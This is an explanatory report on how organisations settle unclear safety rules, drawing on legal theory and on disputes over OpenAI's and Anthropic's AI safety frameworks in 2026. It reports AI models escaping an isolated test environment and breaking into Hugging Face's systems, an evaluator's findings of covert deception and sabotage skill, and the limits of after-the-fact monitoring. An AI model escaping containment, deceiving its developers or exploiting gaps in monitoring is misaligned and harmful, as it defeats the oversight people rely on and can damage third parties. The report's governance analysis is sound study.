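# Unclear safety rules in organisations: escalation routes, named owners and binding rulings

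## What makes a safety rule unclear, and what an escalation route consists of

An escalation route is the set path for sending a question that staff cannot settle to someone with the authority to settle it. Airlines, power companies, banks and AI developers all give their staff written safety rules, and some of those rules turn out to be unclear because the wording is vague, two rules conflict or no rule covers the case at hand. Someone then has to decide what to do, often with a deadline and money at stake. An organisation can settle beforehand who decides, whether colleagues must obey the decision and what they do until it comes, or it can leave these questions to whoever is present at the time. The cases that follow come mainly from the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the others come from aviation, nuclear power, spaceflight and banking, where escalation rules are older and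 accidents have tested them.

### Terms from AI

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review, gives no more precise test than "particularly capable general-purpose AI", and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines these models by capability, without a fixed threshold for computing power. California's 2025 law SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a measurable threshold. It covers general-purpose models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Anyone with the training records can check whether a model meets this threshold, but the number becomes outdated over time, and the law requires a state department to review the definition every year.

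A safety framework is an AI company's published policy linking dangerous model capabilities to required protections. At least twelve companies had published or announced one by November 2025, and many of the measures in them were voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Most frameworks consist of if-then commitments, which require certain protections if a model has a certain capability. The "if" half is a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the framework requires more protection. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve frameworks by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, quotes a threshold from Microsoft. It rates a model as high-risk if the model gives "a meaningful uplift" to someone with, for example, a science degree who is trying to make and deliver a known chemical, biological,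 radiological or nuclear weapon. Somebody has to decide how much help is meaningful. Microsoft defends such qualitative thresholds as flexible while understanding of these risks is still at an early stage.

The "then" half of the commitment is a safeguard, which is a protection the framework requires, such as monitoring, limits on who may use the model, or security controls against theft of its weights (the numbers adjusted in training). All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include safeguards on deployment, and nine include a commitment to stop a deployment if the safeguards are not ready. When a company releases a model, it usually also publishes a system card. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) describes documents of this type as public accounts of a model's capabilities and risks, the measures against those risks, and the reasoning behind the release. A company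 that misreads one of its own safeguards is therefore likely to misdescribe it to the public.

### Vagueness, conflict, gaps and disputed facts

A factory rule that demands "prompt" repair of leaking valves is vague. If a technician finds a slow leak on a Tuesday, the rule doesn't settle whether a repair on Friday is prompt. Rule-makers often have good reason to use vague wording. A speed limit is precise, but traffic law also needs a rule against careless driving because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* explains, people drive badly in too many ways for any single measurement to cover.

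Rules can also conflict even when each is clear on its own. Suppose one rule tells a factory guard to lock the side doors at night against intruders, and another says to leave every exit unlocked while people are at work. During a night shift, the guard cannot follow both. Lawyers mostly handle such conflicts by ranking the rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the United States Constitution, which places federal law above conflicting state law. The paper also describes a legal canon under which two truly contradictory provisions, adopted together, both lose their effect. That may be tolerable in legislation, but in the factory it would leave the guard with no rule about the doors.

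A safety rule can also have a gap. For example, a warehouse may have rules for forklift trucks with drivers and then buy one that drives itself. Some legal theorists deny that such gaps exist. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen held that the law permits whatever it does not forbid, so every possible action already has a legal status. Navarro (2018), in *The Uncertain Limits of Law*, objects that this lumps together trifles, such as moving a little finger, with matters that lawmakers deliberately left to private choice. The self-driving truck fits neither group, because nobody thought of it. A closure rule, which is a standing rule that settles every uncovered case at once, would still give an answer, but that answer would depend entirely on which closure rule the warehouse had picked, not on any thought about the truck. The truck could run under "what is not forbidden is permitted" but not under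 "what nobody has approved is forbidden".

In the last situation, the rule is clear but the facts are in dispute. A crane may not lift in winds above 40 kilometres an hour, and of two gauges on the site one shows 38 and the other 43. Everybody knows what the rule requires, but they disagree about the wind speed. The Argentine legal theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin called this a gap of knowledge, as opposed to a gap of recognition, where the facts are known but the concept is vague. According to *Lagunas de conocimiento y lagunas de reconocimiento* (2006), lawyers use presumptions to deal with missing facts, whereas a vague concept needs redefining. The same article argues that the distinction loses its point if vagueness is itself only a kind of ignorance, as Alchourrón and Bulygin believed. Even then, the distinction is useful to an organisation, because the two questions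 go to different people. A third gauge can settle the wind speed, but no measurement can settle what "prompt" means. A dispute over whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold can be of either sort, or both: the testers may doubt their results, or they may trust the results but be unsure what "meaningful" means.

### Why better drafting does not remove the doubt

Rewriting an unclear rule to make it clearer helps only up to a point. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why in a 1958 lecture, excerpted on the Berkman Klein Center's *legal theory* page, with the now famous example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly keeps out cars, but Hart asked whether it also applies to bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles and aeroplanes. He concluded that general words have a "core of settled meaning" and around it a "penumbra of debatable cases".

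Hart gave the fuller argument in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Part of it concerns language. Guidelines for interpretation can reduce doubt but cannot end it, because they too consist of general words that somebody has to interpret. The deeper part would hold even in a perfect language. People who make rules cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, so their own aims are unfinished. Whoever banned vehicles from the park had decided that quiet was worth the exclusion of cars, buses and motorcycles, but nobody had weighed that quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. The rule therefore contains no answer for the toy car. Someone has to choose, and the choice makes the aim of the rule slightly more definite.

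Drafters can avoid the choice by fixing a definition in advance, but Hart thought this meant deciding future cases without knowing what they would involve. The 10²⁶ figure in SB 53 is an example. The act itself states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, but it leaves those to future legislation.

The American jurist Lon Fuller thought Hart had conceded too little. He imagined some patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is not obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply even the plainest rule without knowing its purpose. Schauer (2008) describes the exchange in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* and notes that Hart meant the example as an answer to the legal realists, which his readers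 easily miss. Hart thought the realists spent so much time on difficult appeals that they took all law to be uncertain. Most applications of most rules are as straightforward as applying this one to a car, and an escalation route is for the rest.

English judges had faced a real version of the puzzle a few years earlier. In *Garner v Burr* (1951), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a man had fitted iron wheels to a chicken coop and towed it down the road behind a tractor, although the law forbade using a vehicle without pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because a chicken coop is not a vehicle. The appeal court held that it was a vehicle for the purposes of this law, which protected road surfaces among other things. Both readings were reasonable, and the law may well have allowed either. The dispute was settled because the appeal court had the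 power to overrule the magistrates.

He and colleagues measured how often readers disagree over loosely worded rules, using language models as the readers. They took 56 principles that Anthropic had written for its Claude models, rephrased them as rules, and asked five language models from other developers whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. They scored disagreement by the entropy of the verdicts, $-\sum_y P(y)\log P(y)$, where $P(y)$ is the share of judges returning verdict $y$; the score is zero when all five agree and rises as they split. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a few, including a rule to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the share was above 85 per cent. A rule about valves should not be expected to produce such figures, because these rules are broad statements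 of value and one dissenter in five was enough to count as disagreement. The researchers also instructed the judges to follow one of twelve methods of interpretation borrowed from law, such as reading narrowly or reading for purpose. On the five most divisive rules, disagreement was generally lower with a method than without one, although for some rules only a few of the methods helped. Some disagreement remained, as Hart had predicted it would among human lawyers.

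### The five parts of an escalation route

If no drafting can remove every doubt about a rule, an organisation has to decide when to resolve the doubts that remain. Hart described two techniques that legal systems use. Under the law of negligence, people judge for themselves what reasonable care requires, and may learn only later, from a court, that they were wrong. In other fields, a legislature sets a loose standard, such as a "safe system" of work, and appoints a body to specify what it means before anyone faces a penalty. An escalation route applies the second technique within an organisation, one question at a time. It has five parts: a trigger, a named owner, a deadline, an interim default and a written record that guides later cases.

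Suppose an AI company's safety framework requires "monitoring of conversations" before the release of any model above its threshold for biological weapons. An engineer has to release such a model on Friday, and on Wednesday notices that the phrase fits two different systems. The first, a filter that checks each exchange as it happens and can cut it off, needs another two weeks of work. The second, which is already running, scans stored conversations overnight and passes the suspicious ones to staff in the morning.

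The trigger is the condition that requires someone to escalate a question. Here it could be that a required safeguard has two plausible readings and only one of them allows the release to go ahead. The engineer does not have to believe that the matter is serious or that the more convenient reading is wrong. Without the trigger, an engineer who has good reason to want Friday to go smoothly can choose the overnight scan in good faith and tell nobody. The company will then have made a decision about its protection against biological weapons without anyone senior knowing.

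The question then has to go to a named owner, the person or body responsible for answering that kind of safety question. In this company, that is the head of safeguards, with a deputy for absences. Without a named owner, the engineer posts the question in a shared channel. A lawyer thinks the framework probably means the filter, a product manager thinks the scan is fine, and the colleague who wrote the sentence is on leave. Neither opinion settles the question, and the engineer will be tempted to quote whichever one suits the plan for Friday.

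A rule's named owner may have the power to issue binding rulings or only to give advice, and a framework that provides for a "safety review" without saying which has left out the most important fact about the review. If the head of safeguards issues a binding ruling that the phrase means the filter, the engineer must follow it until the head of safeguards or someone higher changes it. If the post is only advisory, the same answer is a recommendation, and the executive in charge of the launch may reject it and release on Friday with the scan. A recommendation still has some value, because an executive who overrules it has at least had to look at the problem.

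Friday noon is a sensible deadline for the ruling, after which the question should pass to the owner's superior. Without a deadline, the head of safeguards may reasonably want another week to consult people. The interim default, which is the instruction that applies while a question is waiting, determines what happens to the release during that week. If the default is to hold the release, an owner who never answers can block it indefinitely without giving a reason. If there is no default, the model goes out on Friday because nobody has said no, and the company has unintentionally adopted Kelsen's principle that whatever is not forbidden is permitted.

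Holding the release is the better default in this example because the two possible mistakes are so unequal. A needless delay costs some days of revenue. A release with too weak a safeguard may give a dangerous person real help, and withdrawing the model on Monday would not undo that. In other cases stopping can be the more dangerous choice, as with a surgeon halfway through an operation, so each kind of question needs its own default.

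Suppose the head of safeguards rules for the filter on Friday morning, because the safeguard exists to stop dangerous help before it reaches the user. The written record should include the question, both readings, the answer and that reason, and be kept where other release teams will look. Courts achieve something similar by following their earlier rulings. In cases like Fuller's, the reason matters as much as the answer. If another team releases a model next spring that takes orders from laboratory software and has no conversations in the ordinary sense, that team will learn more from the safeguard's stated purpose than from the word itself. Without a record, the team will have to ask again or guess, and may end up with the overnight scan, in which case two system cards would use the same phrase for different protections. A good record also helps the framework's writers see which sentence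 to clarify, much as public agencies issue regulations to clarify a vague statute.

### Asking and reporting

On Wednesday the engineer has nothing to report, because nobody has broken a rule. Many organisations have better channels for reporting breaches than for asking what a rule means, and the law encourages this. SB 53, in the text that AGORA reproduces, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days of discovering them. It also exempts certain employees' reports from public-records law, but neither provision would get the engineer an answer about the rule by Friday.

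A channel for reporting breaches and a channel for asking what a rule means need nearly opposite designs. Someone who reports a breach may need secrecy and a path around the manager who committed it. Questions are best asked openly, because the rule's owner needs the details and other teams need to read the answer. Where only a reporting line exists, the engineer must either accuse a colleague or keep quiet, and most people in that position will keep quiet. Treating a breach as a question also does harm. If the head of safeguards has ruled for the filter and the launch team releases with the scan anyway, the rule's meaning is already settled. A colleague who then escalates the matter as a question about wording lets the launch team reargue a point it has lost.

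## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: a disputed clause and a delayed danger rating, 2026

OpenAI has had a safety framework since December 2023. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from 15 April 2025, and people outside the company disagreed with OpenAI twice in 2026 about what it required. The February dispute was about whether a clause on safeguards covered a new coding model. In July, they disagreed about whether two other models had become so good at hacking that the framework required OpenAI to stop developing them.

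### Who decides under version 2

The framework tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two capability thresholds. A model counts as "High" if it would significantly worsen an existing danger, and OpenAI then needs sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model counts as "Critical" if it would create an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development, even if nobody plans to release the model. The framework is concerned with harm on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

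Under Appendix B of the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. It then advises "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk, so the group's recommendation is not binding. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, also describes the group's guidance as going to leadership "for final decisions".

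The appendix adds, "for the avoidance of doubt", that leadership can also decide without the group, because the group does not have the ability to "filibuster", the US Senate term for blocking a vote by prolonging debate. OpenAI evidently wanted to prevent a slow review from becoming a veto, but a deadline would have done that while keeping the review compulsory. As written, the text lets the chief executive skip the group even when it is ready to answer. The chief executive's side also appoints the group's members and chair to one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them.

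The board of directors is the only body in the chain that can bind the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision "where necessary". However, no rule sends a contested launch to the board before it goes ahead, so any reversal would come after the launch unless the committee was already following the decision.

Questions about which systems the framework covers are decided differently. It applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and to some internal-only systems, such as agents that represent "a substantial increase in the capability frontier". People can easily disagree about what is substantial. Section 3.2 says the Safety Advisory Group makes "the final determination" when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. That sentence supplies a trigger, a named owner and what looks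 like a binding ruling, but it conflicts with Appendix B, which gives leadership "all final decisions". Lawyers usually let the more specific of two conflicting provisions prevail, which would give the group the last word on coverage, although a chief executive who disliked the answer could cite the appendix.

The text is less definite on whether a model has reached a threshold. The group can "determine" that it has, but the determination again leads only to a recommendation. For other doubts about wording, such as what a safeguard clause requires, there is no counterpart to section 3.2. The group is the obvious place to ask because it oversees "adherence" to the framework, but teams are not required to ask, and there is no deadline for an answer and no default to follow in the meantime. Employees can raise concerns about possible violations or the framework's "implementation" through a company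 policy on raising concerns, but this is closer to a reporting line than a way to get a ruling. OpenAI does promise a written record of the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the group's recommendations.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex clause

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* for a model that writes software and can work on long tasks with little supervision. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The model had reached OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. In one of them, a set of simulated network attacks, it succeeded in 80 per cent of the scenarios, against 53 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI considered such results necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It had no definitive evidence that the model had this level of ability, but applied the rating as a precaution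 because it could not rule it out.

The rating activated one row of the framework's main table. That row's safeguards column requires security controls, protections against misuse, and protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. The requirement's only condition is about scale.

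The neighbouring column, which describes the risk, is worded differently. OpenAI warns there that a model able to get past its technical controls could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk, but the sentence opens with "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack without a human directing it. Readers therefore have to decide whether the misalignment safeguards are due for every model rated High in cybersecurity, or only for those that also have long-range autonomy.

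A second table raises the same doubt. It lists "research categories", abilities that OpenAI is studying but does not yet track formally, including long-range autonomy. The response listed for autonomy is to require a misalignment safeguards report "if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories". Taken alone, those words cover every High model, but their place in the autonomy row may mean that they apply only to autonomous models. The column is headed "Potential response", so it is also unclear whether the row imposes a duty at all.

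OpenAI chose the narrower meaning. In a note near the end of the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that safeguards were required regardless of autonomy. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when the two abilities occur together, and that future versions of the framework would make this more explicit. It added that it had no evidence of long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

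The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The accusation had legal weight because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the exchange. The Midas Project said that the High rating had triggered the requirement for misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote of the rule that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

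There is a fair case for OpenAI's reading. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so each safeguard should address a risk in the same row, and the only risk in the cybersecurity row that misalignment safeguards would address is the one with the autonomy condition. That condition would also explain why the cybersecurity row has a misalignment requirement at its High level when the rows for biological weapons and AI research do not. This is an argument from purpose, like Fuller's about the truck on the pedestal.

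The critics' reading has support beyond the clause's literal wording. The drafters attached conditions to individual safeguards, requiring misuse protections for external deployment and misalignment protections for large-scale internal deployment. They could have added autonomy as a condition but did not. A stronger point, which neither side made in the reported exchange, comes from Appendix C.2, where OpenAI lists the claims it could use to show that its misalignment safeguards are good enough. One of them is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", and the suggested evidence is evaluations showing that the model cannot act autonomously. If the requirement applied only to autonomous models, this claim could never succeed when the requirement applied. The appendix makes more sense if the requirement covers every High model and a lack of autonomy is one way of meeting it. OpenAI calls the appendix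 illustrative, so the point is not conclusive. The text still favours the critics more than the note in the system card suggests, though the risk column is enough to make the clause unclear.

On OpenAI's reading, it needed a safeguards report only if the model was autonomous enough to be dangerous. On the critics' reading, OpenAI could still have argued that GPT-5.3-Codex fell below that level, but it would have had to put its evidence in a safeguards report and persuade the Safety Advisory Group that the evidence was sufficient.

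OpenAI would have found it hard to supply good evidence. It acknowledged in the card that it had no robust evaluations or threshold for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies, of which it named only TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out at a computer's command line. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove this, because one of its earlier, weaker models already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

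The card's evidence on autonomy is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre saw it continue to make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in a benchmark run by the security company Irregular. Its autonomy could have improved and still fallen short of what it would need to complete a severe attack alone, so OpenAI's judgment may well have been correct. But the company treated its two uncertainties in opposite ways. It applied the safeguards for hacking because it could not rule out High ability, but left them off for autonomy for lack of evidence, even though it had only proxies to go on.

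It is also doubtful that the existing protections would have met the stricter reading. OpenAI was monitoring its internal coding agents, but asynchronously, so the checks ran after the model had acted. The overnight scan in the example of the Friday release has the same weakness. In the card, the company conceded that such monitoring does not prevent harm in a way "that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal deployment. OpenAI did think the monitoring gave some sign that the model had little tendency towards misalignment. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found low but non-zero rates of covert deceptive behaviour. It also found that the model had become markedly better at sabotaging machine-learning work when instructed to, and warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based on what a model cannot do.

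The clarification appeared in the system card at release, but the clause concerns internal deployment, and by OpenAI's own account the model was already in internal use. The public therefore learned what the rule meant only after OpenAI had acted on that meaning. The note does not identify who settled the question or when, and it gives no reasons beyond the company's intention. The group's reported role was to confirm that the model had not shown long-range autonomy, which is different from ruling on whether autonomy mattered. Under Version 2, the group reviews proposed amendments to the framework and leadership decides on them. An amendment before the launch would have given critics a clear text and created a clear standard to enforce under SB 53.

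California's attorney general was the only body that might have given an outside answer. In February the office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not comment on investigations, or even confirm or deny that one existed. A finding that OpenAI had broken the law could have cost the company millions of dollars. Without a public ruling, the company's note remained the only official interpretation of the clause.

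### The July models and the meaning of "Critical"

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment during an evaluation of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI (2026) identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had recently released, and a more capable research prototype that it had never meant to release. OpenAI had rated Sol as High, and the incident raised the question of whether either model was Critical.

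Under version 2, a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in two ways. It qualifies if, without human involvement, it can build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" against "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit attacks a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and a hardened system is one deliberately strengthened against attack. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

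Several specialists thought the models had reached this level, according to Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026). Calvin said it looked "awfully like" the internal model had met the Critical criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading, it had met them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked if the incident did not cross it.

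Johnston also noted a weakness in this argument. The words "of all severity levels" might require a model to show that it can exploit even the most serious kinds of flaw, such as those that give an attacker control of an operating system's core, and it was unclear whether the models had done so at Hugging Face. Other words in the same sentence are also open to dispute. A break-in at one company does not obviously demonstrate an ability against "many" systems, and people may disagree about whether an AI company's servers are "critical".

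None of these doubts affects the alternative test, which does not mention severity or number. A dispute over that test would be about whether the strategy was novel, whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and how specific the models' instructions were. OpenAI called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" and concluded that advanced models can find and exploit "novel attack paths" in real systems. It thus came close to conceding that the strategy was novel, but it did not concede that the target was hardened. The specialists therefore had a serious but inconclusive argument, and the person who could have settled it was inside OpenAI.

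OpenAI could not have answered by pointing to its safeguards, because a capability threshold measures what a model can do without them. The company had run the evaluation with some protections switched off, and later stated that the protections on its public products would have prevented the incident, which is relevant to the danger from a released model. Under the framework, OpenAI must test versions that seldom refuse dangerous requests and treat the results as a lower bound. The Safety Advisory Group may also weigh all available evidence, including a real intrusion, which provides a kind of evidence that no benchmark does.

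The company did not directly answer Nolan's question about the rating and referred to a review under way with outside advisers. On 28 July it promised to take the completed review to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee "under our Preparedness Framework". The question had reached its proper owners, but with no date for their answer.

In a post of 7 August, OpenAI restated its existing rating for Sol, writing that it had assessed previous models, including Sol, as High rather than Critical. Its announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September gave no rating for the prototype. In the last of these, OpenAI described a different model as the first it was designating as Critical, so it had not given the prototype that designation by then. The announcements do not show whether the group examined the prototype and found it below the threshold or never rated it.

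OpenAI may have had no duty to rate the prototype. The framework covers new or updated "deployments", and the prototype was a research model under test. But Section 3.2 also covers some internal agents, and models in development that OpenAI forecasts could pose a severe risk. The Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision in ambiguous cases, such as whether the prototype fitted either description. If the group ruled on this, OpenAI did not announce the ruling in those posts.

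The incident also reopened the February dispute. OpenAI had argued that the misalignment safeguards did not apply to GPT-5.3-Codex because it lacked long-range autonomy. The July models had reportedly operated independently for days, and Johnston asked Nolan, "where are the safeguards now". On OpenAI's own reading, the safeguards are required when a model has both a High rating and long-range autonomy. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI's remaining defence would be that a test run is not a "large-scale internal deployment". That may be right, but the clause would then not cover the activity in which the harm occurred.

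The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports, from the company's technical account, that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Version 2 of the framework says OpenAI "can request" a fast-tracked report to the Safety Advisory Group if a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, so the people who see a warning have to judge how serious it is. They would not have had to make that judgment if the framework had a compulsory trigger, such as any unauthorised connection to the internet during a hacking test.

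### What "halt further development" required

If a model is Critical in cybersecurity, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is a strong interim default, but the clause does not make clear whether the halt applies to one model or to everything built with the same methods. The halt also ends once OpenAI has "specified" these measures, which could mean only writing them down. Other passages partly address this by requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, which means the safeguards must exist.

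If the prototype was Critical, the clause would have required a halt in July, because version 2 contains security controls and example safeguards only for the High level. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. For that model, this had much the same effect as a halt. If the clause also covered successors built in the same way, a Critical rating would have required OpenAI to stop more than the prototype. Without the rating, it was impossible to say whether OpenAI had to do so.

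The next case concerned Astra, a model that OpenAI was preparing for release and that had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in Astra. It introduced stricter isolation, tighter access and wider monitoring. It paused the activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements and let the others continue.

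The framework has no rule for a model that might be Critical. In February, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, so it treated the model as High. Following the same practice in August would have meant treating Astra as Critical and stopping its development until a Critical standard existed. Section 4.4 supports a milder response. It requires additional safeguards during development for models that have reached Critical "or are forecasted to reach" it, and does not mention a halt. OpenAI's partial pause fits that section well. OpenAI could also have argued that its new controls were the missing standard, and that work complying with them could therefore continue under the framework, but it did not present them that way.

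Even specialist reporters gave different accounts of Astra's status. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reported that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had assessed its capabilities as "critical". The first account is accurate, and the difference mattered because whether the halt clause applied depended on the classification.

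On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a larger slowdown. For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results) on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as did Astra work that met the strictest controls, but a significant number of other Astra tasks waited. OpenAI later explained that the two-week pause had followed the Hugging Face incident. The pause was a response to a security failure, so it cannot simply count as compliance with the halt clause.

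The interim default for the paused work was clear. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as explaining that training runs had to be brought up to the new requirements and "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads". Teams had to show that their runs complied before proceeding, and nobody had to prove that a particular run was dangerous to stop it.

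The new monitoring system, which uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors, went further and included a deadline. If it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI still had no time limit for deciding the much larger question of whether Astra was Critical.

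In the same post, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, which Constantin reported as a rewrite. OpenAI wanted to bring together the safeguards for training and deployment and better reflect the abilities of future models. It had anticipated a different course in version 2, writing in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. That expectation was weaker than a commitment, but it was the reason version 2 could leave the Critical standard blank.

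OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, before the rewrite was finished. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, and in the same post it judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It released Astra on 3 September, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

The evidence for the designation included expert tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks, and in the operating system it went from an ordinary account to full control. This partly answered Johnston's doubt about the most serious kinds of flaw. But OpenAI did not explain how it had interpreted "all severity levels", and in its summary of the finding it referred to exploiting unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" without mentioning severity. It also did not explain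 why these targets were enough to count as "many". People applying the threshold to the next model can compare it with Astra, but OpenAI gave no reasoning that would help them decide a less clear case.

Once OpenAI made the designation, the condition for a halt was clearly met. Yet development did not stop on 1 September, and the large run had resumed four days before. This is consistent with the clause only if OpenAI had by then specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had introduced new requirements, and it wrote that the run restarted after they were in place. If those requirements were the Critical standard, the halt had ended before the designation formally triggered it. *Path to Astra* does not mention the halt clause, so outsiders have to infer this justification.

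OpenAI tightened its controls more than three weeks before the formal rating and, by its own account, delayed parts of Astra's development and its release. This was better than waiting for certainty before taking any precaution, and the partial pause served the clause's aim of preventing development without adequate protection. But at no point could anyone outside OpenAI check whether the company was following the rule. OpenAI decided when "cannot rule out" became "meets", and the framework does not limit how long a model may remain at "cannot rule out". By the time the rating triggered the halt, OpenAI had already decided that the conditions for continuing were in place. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security drew a harsher conclusion from the August pause, telling Infosecurity Magazine that there needs to be "meaningful oversight and accountability" because these companies cannot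 be trusted to police themselves.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the promised rewrite of the framework by early December 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model's release, still used the Critical criteria of April 2025. On 18 November, the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from training to deployment but does not replace the framework. Meanwhile, the February reading has become established through use. In the Astra card, OpenAI wrote that the framework required safeguards for internal deployment because of the model's hacking ability "and ability to act autonomously". Astra had both abilities, so the safeguards were required under either reading.

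## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and the correction of unclear wording

In February 2026 OpenAI had to decide what its clause on misalignment safeguards meant, but its framework did not assign that decision to anyone in particular. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023 and creates the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to handle such questions. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, lists "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" among the officer's duties.

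Version 3.4 does not name the officer. The news site AI Productivity reported that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and chief science officer, took over the post from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, in October 2024. In April 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, still counted the chief science officer among those with a veto over big advances in capability, which fits with Kaplan having kept the job. A co-founder can refuse a chief executive more easily than a junior compliance officer could. But Kaplan is also a senior executive of the company whose releases the officer approves, so the post is not independent.

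### Who decides what

The officer shares power with the chief executive, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board. Their most regular decision concerns the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to set out the dangers of its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. The table shows who does what under version 3.4.

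| Decision | Who prepares or proposes it | Who decides | Who else has a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an unclear clause means | No set procedure | The officer | Nobody |
| Whether a Risk Report is adequate, and which development or release plans follow from it | Internal experts | The chief executive and the officer | The board and the Trust, informed afterwards |
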